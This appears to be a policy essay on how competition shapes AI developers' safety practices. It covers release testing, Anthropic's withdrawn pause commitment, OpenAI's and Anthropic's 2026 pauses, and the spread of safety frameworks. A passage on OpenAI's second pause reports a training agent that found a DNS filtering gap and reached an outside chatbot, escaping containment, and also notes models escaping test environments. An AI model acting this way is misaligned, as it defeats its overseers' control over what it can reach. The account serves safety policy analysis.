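That episode is also the best argument for releasing early, since users spotted within days what the company's tests had missed. If a fault is easy to see and reverse, a developer may learn more from a small public trial than from another month of internal testing. A trial works less well if it includes every free user, as Google's did, and it can't work for open-weight models, which the developer can't recall. It also isn't a sensible way to find out whether a model helps people make weapons.

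A short test before release could also be part of a longer programme. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests testing a model at intervals throughout its life, for instance when it passes the previous best model during training, when the developer gives it new tools, or when outside advances make it more capable. A company that did this might spend more time on testing overall but less just before release. The length of the final test is therefore a poor measure of a company's care unless we also know what testing it did earlier.

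Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Developers could record when testers found each serious fault. If nearly all turned up in the first two days, short tests would miss little, but the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that some took months to find in 2023. Developers could also list the tests they dropped since the previous model and the hours experts spent on the rest. Outsiders could compare testing times with rivals' launch dates. If testing times fell most just before a rival's launch, neglect would be a more likely cause than automation, which should shorten every test.

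The most direct check would be to let outside testers keep working for two months after release and count the serious faults the original test missed. This would not delay the release.

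## Promises to pause development

Unlike a long test, which eventually ends, a promise to stop developing AI until the safeguards are ready could delay a company for years, because nobody knows when they will be ready. Under the keep-or-drop rule, d has no upper limit, so competition should remove such a promise before almost any other safety practice. Anthropic made one in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

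### How the wording changed

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 includes the bioweapon classifiers. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

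In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could follow the safety procedures they required. Mowshowitz quotes this commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

Anthropic's pause commitment always had an exception for dangerous rivals, and the exception widened over the early versions of the policy, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the AI policy research group GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it covered any leading developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it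 would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix on competitors lists the cases in which Anthropic would still delay. The latest version found, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps those cases and adds a looser statement.

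| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | How rivals affect this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever safeguards fall behind capabilities | Exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Whenever it lacks adequate safeguards | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | If it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards | It promises a delay only in these two cases |
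| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same two cases | It would also "strongly consider pausing" in others |

Both cases apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, that meant a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under the appendix, if a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model.

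Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, and in both, delay would do little harm to its competitive position. In the first, it has a clear lead and can wait without being overtaken. In the second, every close rival is also being careful, so the others are accepting delays too. The appendix contains no promise for when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when waiting would most harm Anthropic's position. One such rival is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise, because the condition applies to *all* competitors with highly capable models.

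In April, Anthropic added the wording about "strongly" considering a pause, and described that revision as mostly a clarification. The wording makes clear that the company is still free to pause development. But an outsider could hardly show that Anthropic had broken a promise to consider something. The company can also replace the whole policy without advance notice, since it only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It has published nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

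### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was the collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Kaplan told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar worries about slowing down without regulation.

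In its February post, Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were ambiguous too, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
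- **No federal regulation.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clear. Instead, Washington gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards that no company can build alone.** The research organisation RAND has defined a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from the national security community.

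These reasons explain why a pause might have come soon and lasted a long time, but not why Anthropic should carry on. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not build the required safeguards. A developer without rivals could have waited for better tests, new laws and government help. Kaplan's remark therefore comes closest to the decisive reason, which was the fear of falling behind competitors.

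The decision still differs from an ordinary case of cutting safety, because Anthropic gave up a promise that would have become harder to keep later and lowered none of its existing safeguards. It also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund report another argument for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expected to build. This fits the argument, because by then the admission no longer triggered an automatic pause. But the disclosure was in a share prospectus, where securities law gives companies other reasons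 to be frank.

The threshold had also been lower in an earlier version of the policy, which set it at the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed that requirement.

### An honest correction or a broken promise?

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then became more positive. They compared three things Anthropic could have done:

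1. Keep the promise and actually pause, at the price of falling behind.
2. Keep the promise and use the exception for rivals when the time came, which would tempt the company to argue that its own models added little risk.
3. Drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in exchange.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers released models and some internal ones, and explains why the company decided to proceed. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding.

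The two researchers still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report that admits high risk and justifies release anyway will attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the added transparency. They say Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

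A non-binding goal can produce real work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished building a method for finding jailbreaks that was meant to be at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. But this goal did not require Anthropic to hold back a model, so meeting it is weak evidence that the company would meet a non-binding goal that did.

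Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says this helped employees justify working there to people who feared AI.

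If Habryka is right, the promise earned Anthropic goodwill and perhaps recruits in 2023, years before the company would have to sacrifice anything to keep it. Such a promise is hard to keep because the company already has the benefits by the time it must make the sacrifice. Withdrawing it also makes later promises less credible, including those of other developers. Mowshowitz thinks the change has made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another enough to coordinate.

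Mowshowitz and the GovAI researchers disagree less than their tones suggest. Both prefer an open withdrawal to a quiet one, and Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. But he thinks a company with good reasons to break its word should still face consequences for having given it. The published exceptions give Anthropic a partial defence, since careful readers could have seen that the commitment was conditional, but they do little to excuse employees who told outsiders that it was firm.

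### Similar clauses elsewhere

OpenAI had added a competitor clause to its own safety framework ten months before Anthropic's change. In the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

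Google DeepMind and Meta also made versions of the promise. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put a model on hold or take other protective steps if the model was nearing a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. Meta said in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce. By July 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated their commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the AI race, and the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, but Anthropic's own documents support what they said about Anthropic.

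Competitor clauses interact, so one careless release can loosen several policies at once. If one developer releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, and Anthropic no longer has to match the careful companies, because not every close rival is careful. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguards can tighten its policy, but only for safeguards that cost it no more than they cost the rival.

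### OpenAI's pauses

Less than six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI began pausing work that its framework had not obviously forced it to pause.

In early August 2026, OpenAI stopped some internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model, and delayed its wider release after finding that the model was much better at cybersecurity tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown, including a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. The company also moved resources towards safety, according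 to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given any model. *Path to Astra* describes the model as able, with the right tools, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared to release it with stronger safeguards, and it was on the market by September 11.

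The August pause delayed Astra by some weeks, but OpenAI apparently didn't lose many customers. By September 11 the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

The second pause began after a smaller incident on September 20. An agent looking up information inside a closed training environment used the search tool it was given, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. After the July break-in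 began, OpenAI had taken over a week to find the agents responsible.

The kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools until October 1. ChatGPT and OpenAI's business service continued as normal.

OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which the agent escaped. The agent had escaped even though training already penalised such escapes, so the company planned a new run with more work on alignment. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the rules that followed. Frontier training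 now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

At the illustrative race intensity of $13 million a week, an eleven-day halt costs about $20 million, plus whatever OpenAI had spent on the abandoned run. The cost could be much higher if the halt delayed a major model. But OpenAI stayed near the front of the race, since Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models in November. The shortage of computing power may also have reduced the cost of the pause, because some chips not used for training can serve customers instead.

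### Anthropic's delay

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed evidence of danger that was hard to ignore, but Anthropic said no incident had triggered the delay it announced on November 30, 2026. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

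None of the cases in Anthropic's appendix seems to have required the six-week delay. Anthropic delayed under its general freedom to stop, so the vague wording added in April had some effect. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic's chief executive called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Companies that close together can rarely claim a clear lead.

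Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects, which will make up "some (but far from all)" of the time lost to the delay, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security. Such people are scarce, so Anthropic is probably sacrificing more than the lost time alone.

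Investors did not visibly object to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because unconfirmed rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. The company also had reason to improve its reputation. Eleven days earlier, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

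Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever gave up something important by pausing for an extended period. The six-week pause, during which smaller projects continued, probably doesn't meet that standard, but it is a counterexample to the simpler view that no developer will accept a delay while its rivals carry on.

### Why short pauses happen

The most obvious difference is length. At $13 million a week, Anthropic's six-week delay costs $78 million and a two-year pause costs about $1.35 billion. The real gap is larger, because the loss per week grows. When the leading companies are a few months apart, a developer can lose six weeks and still have one of the best models. After a year it would be selling an outdated one, and customers and researchers would start to leave. Meta's delay of Muse also had a definite end, after which Meta would have a product to sell.

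An incident gives a company more reason to pause for its own sake. After the July break-in, OpenAI faced possible lawsuits, worried staff and the prospect of another attack, so stopping to repair the containment protected the company as well as outsiders. A pause promised in advance mostly protects the public against a danger that the company has not yet seen.

It is also easier to recognise an incident than to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. It was clear that an agent had reached an outside chatbot on September 20, but Anthropic spent months unsure whether its models had passed a biological threshold. When a threshold is ambiguous, a manager who wants to continue can always ask for another test.

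Rivals react to the same events, which makes the race less intense for everyone. Anthropic found that its own models had escaped from test environments over the summer. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training, according to 北京商报. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that companies might need to slow down as monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Altman also discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though an agreement looked difficult.

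The people in charge at the time decide whether to pause, and they know what the company will lose by it. To keep a promise made years earlier, they must accept losses that someone else guessed at. Mowshowitz, who praises Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon, has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take one later.

Short pauses are a poor replacement for the promise to pause development. They usually depend on a failure that the company notices and survives, whereas Anthropic's old policy was meant to stop development before the first catastrophic failure. The developer also decides how long a pause lasts. OpenAI resumed after eleven days because it judged its own repairs sufficient.

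Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants laws that would let government agencies block the training or release of models whose safeguards have fallen behind. Such laws would resemble Anthropic's original promise, but they would bind every American developer and Anthropic could not withdraw them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for both collective action by the companies and government intervention.

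Amodei also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This promise is also open-ended, and it depends on the company's own opinion. A decision in January to extend the delay would be a better test of Anthropic's willingness to wait, especially if OpenAI has released a stronger model by then.

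## The race-to-the-top argument and the spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic hoped other companies would copy its Responsible Scaling Policy, including the promise it later withdrew. It still says risk governance should be "exportable". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the general idea a "race to the top". This is the main argument for expecting a safety-focused company to raise its rivals' standards.

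Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the aim as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. His second essay, from November, explains how he thinks this works. Combined with a post that Anthropic published in February, the essays give an argument in four steps:

1. A company at the frontier adopts a safety practice and stays competitive, which shows that others could afford it too.
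2. Recruits reward the company for the practice, and sometimes customers and journalists do as well.
3. Rivals copy the practice so as not to lose out.
4. Lawmakers make it compulsory, which binds the companies that did not copy it.

Amodei adds that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

### What recruits can do

Amodei's main example is hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of "some responsible or positive practice X". When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X.

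Companies could plausibly copy a rival's safety practice to avoid losing researchers, who are expensive. Suppose copying the practice costs a company $20 million a year, and without it the company loses three researchers worth $10 million each. Copying it then saves the company $10 million. Once both companies have the practice, it no longer gives either an advantage in recruiting, but it can last because a company that dropped it would lose recruits.

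Recruits are also better informed than customers. A researcher with two job offers can ask friends at each company how long the last round of tests took, or whether managers listen to the safety team. Competition for recruits could therefore protect some safety measures that customers never see.

But the evidence for the example is thin. Amodei is the only source, and he names neither X nor the companies that became interested in it. Companies can also be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise X, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about it.

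### Who published a framework, and when

Safety frameworks are a better test because companies publish them on known dates. Anthropic counts their spread as a success, and wrote in February that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

By December 2025 twelve companies had safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies had promised at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for severe risks, and four more joined later. The original sixteen had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish theirs.

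| Date | Who published a framework | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The summit had met a month earlier |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit opened four days later |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver | The Paris deadline was approaching |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42, xAI (draft) | The Paris summit met |
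| August 2025 | xAI (final version) | EU duties for the most powerful models had just begun |

Nvidia is the twelfth. Magic is an American coding start-up, Naver is a South Korean internet company, Cohere is a Canadian developer, and G42 is an Emirati one.

Half of the twelve companies published their safety frameworks in a single month, 17 months after Anthropic. If they had been responding to the loss of recruits, the dates would probably have been more scattered. Meta published a week before the Paris summit, and had released a generation of Llama models since Anthropic's policy came out. The companies' promise to governments, which had a deadline, explains this timing much better than competition does.

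All twelve companies also signed the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu (Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents. So 12 of the 20 signatories had published the frameworks they promised, while METR found no framework from any company that had not signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, still had none in mid-2026.

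OpenAI's reasons for adopting a framework are harder to determine. Before the 2023 summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI replied in October, about five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, that it was already working on a "risk-informed development policy", which became its Preparedness Framework. The idea also did not start with Anthropic. METR, which does not compete with either company, introduced it earlier in 2023.

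Anthropic's example probably still mattered, mainly because it gave governments a precedent to point to. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to hold back models they could not keep below them, which closely resembles what Anthropic had published eight months before. Governments can more easily ask twenty companies for such a document when one company already has one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when one developer commits to a measure, others can no longer easily call it impractical.

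Chinese developers have recently begun to publish more about safety, though mostly test reports rather than frameworks. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to September 2026, in which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Since then Tencent has published an 81-page system card that includes outside tests. DeepSeek has paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. The change could be a race to the top, but Chinese companies also have good reason to prepare for regulation.

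### From pledges to laws

The fourth step has gone furthest. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to publish frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

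The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, under which they give regulators a safety framework. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused in 2025, so Meta has to show compliance in some other way.

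Anthropic credits the voluntary frameworks with informing these laws, and Williams and Freund call the frameworks a foundation for regulation. The laws resemble the frameworks so closely that the influence is hard to dispute. The laws also influence companies that competition did not. The Future of Life Institute observed in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

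The penalties are small. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less or to make their promises vague.

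Rivals may also accept the easy part of a practice while opposing the demanding part. Publishing a framework takes a developer little effort, but an outside auditor can find fault and may need answers before a release can go ahead. The New York assembly member Alex Bores criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

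### Did the substance spread, or only the document?

METR compared the twelve frameworks by checking whether each contained certain elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Some arrangement for accountability | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
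| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

On this evidence, the companies copied a good deal, even the clauses about halting development. But the evidence includes vague clauses as well as firm ones, and several of the firmest have since become weaker, as the last section described.

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, looked at what the clauses commit a company to. They scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies have some arrangement for accountability, yet the median score for governance was only 20%. Many of the important commitments use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

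The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score that any of the twelve companies had achieved on each criterion into one imaginary framework.

| Area | Median company | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap between the two columns is a rough measure of how much companies have not copied from each other. A company could score three times the median by adopting only commitments that at least one rival has already made.

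The gap is widest in governance, which ought to be the easiest area to copy because a company needs no scientific advance to appoint a senior officer responsible for risk. Anthropic is the only one of the twelve companies to document such a post in detail. Three others mention something similar, and the remaining eight scored zero. The salary is a trivial expense, so rivals were probably deterred by the loss of freedom, since such an officer might one day tell the chief executive not to release a model.

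The researchers graded documents, so their scores underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that ignores its own framework. They note that low marks may be natural in such a young field. Their comparison dates from December 2025, before most of the state laws took effect.

There is also some evidence about conduct. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House covering matters such as testing and security, and nine more joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all sixteen on how well they kept them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, each scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

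The Forum publishes technical advice that may have helped its members. But its members are also the large developers with the most staff to spare, and the companies that signed first were probably already doing the most. If so, Forum membership did not cause the good scores.

### The chemical industry's experiment

Responsible Care, a much older programme in the chemical industry, shows what can happen when an industry adopts common safety rules that nobody enforces. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's American trade association created Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

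Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes called for each company to work on reducing its waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association, which required no outside checks. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time researchers studied the program, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

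In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used government records on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, and worked in three steps:

1. They added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, counting the more toxic ones more heavily. A facility's total was E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …, where each e is the pounds released of one chemical and each w is its toxicity weight.
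2. They predicted the total for a facility of the same size, in the same branch of the industry and the same year. Subtracting this prediction from E showed whether the facility was dirtier than expected.
3. They averaged the results for each company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than others in their sector. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They therefore hesitated to conclude that Responsible Care had harmed its members' environmental performance, though they found no evidence that it had helped.

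King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a smoke screen. If outsiders cannot tell careful members from careless ones, careless members get the same good reputation with less effort, so the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to join.

One of their results is more favourable to the race-to-the-top argument. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members began to improve faster after the programme started. King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have done so because Responsible Care drew attention to them. If so, a voluntary standard could raise an industry's performance without improving the companies that signed up to it.

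King and Lenox contrast this with American nuclear power, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, has a good reputation for reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer companies to deal with, and they competed less. It could also show its findings to the government regulator, which it did twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by informed outsiders.

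By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Before 2026, AI safety frameworks had the same weakness as Responsible Care, since each company wrote its own targets and judged its own progress. The new state laws add a penalty, and the Illinois audits will add an outside auditor with access. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete far harder than electric utilities did. King and Lenox's test would be hard to repeat on AI companies because outsiders have no equivalent of the government's pollution records.

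### Are the laggards catching up?

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since late 2024. For the latest, it collected public documents and companies' survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, using their own judgment to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

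| Developer | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F |

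OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved closer to Anthropic, as expected in a race to the top, but most of the other companies don't seem to be doing the same. Meta has climbed from last place in the first edition to fourth in the latest, but xAI now has a lower grade than it started with, and the three companies with an F come from the United States, China and Europe.

Small changes in these grades mean little. If two of the seven experts each raised a company's grade by a full letter, its average would rise by 0.29, almost the difference between a C and a C+. The panel has changed between editions, and so has the list of indicators, which had 33 entries in the summer of 2025. The grades also cover much more than frameworks. They are reliable enough to show that xAI and OpenAI are far apart, but not that OpenAI got worse in the first half of 2026.

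### The least careful company

A race to the top puts pressure on companies that want the same recruits and customers as the leader, but much less on a company that has decided to do without them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised this problem when he announced his departure in January 2025. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the race towards artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble" and warned that even if one company wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up.

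An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose four careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth, careless one has a 10% chance. If the chances are independent, the risk that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 = 13.5%

The total risk falls only to 11.8% if the four careful companies halve theirs, but to 8.7% if the careless one does. A race among the top three could therefore produce real improvements and still leave most of the risk.

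A supporter can reply that the fourth step exists for this reason, and that xAI and Mistral now face legal duties they would never have taken on to attract recruits. This reply depends on the strength of the laws, which so far mostly require companies to publish documents. A careless company is also less dangerous if its models are far behind the frontier, but this point is weaker than it used to be because the best open-weight models are only some months behind.

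### Leading also speeds up the field

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better when the careful company is in the lead, because it then has more influence over the others, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on the whole. In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works when the careful company is behind, though less powerfully.

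Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to start a race to the top on safety, which leads other companies to join both races. If a company can raise safety standards without being in the lead, it has less justification for trying to be first.

The acceleration began before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his later co-founders worked on those models. In January 2020 some of them published a paper showing how predictably language models improve with more data, parameters and computing power. Rivals read it and built larger models. Supporters answer that someone else would soon have discovered the same thing, and that it was better for people worried about safety to be at the front. There is no way to test this, but large competitors did not fully commit to the approach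 until ChatGPT had proved popular.

An experiment gives some reason to worry about companies that trail the leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round.

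These results have opposite implications for Anthropic. If companies respond to what their rivals did last, visible caution by one company may encourage caution in others. But when Anthropic pulls ahead, the companies behind it have a stronger reason to take risks. The participants were playing a game, not sitting on company boards with billions of dollars at stake, so the experiment is better evidence that both effects exist than of how large they are.

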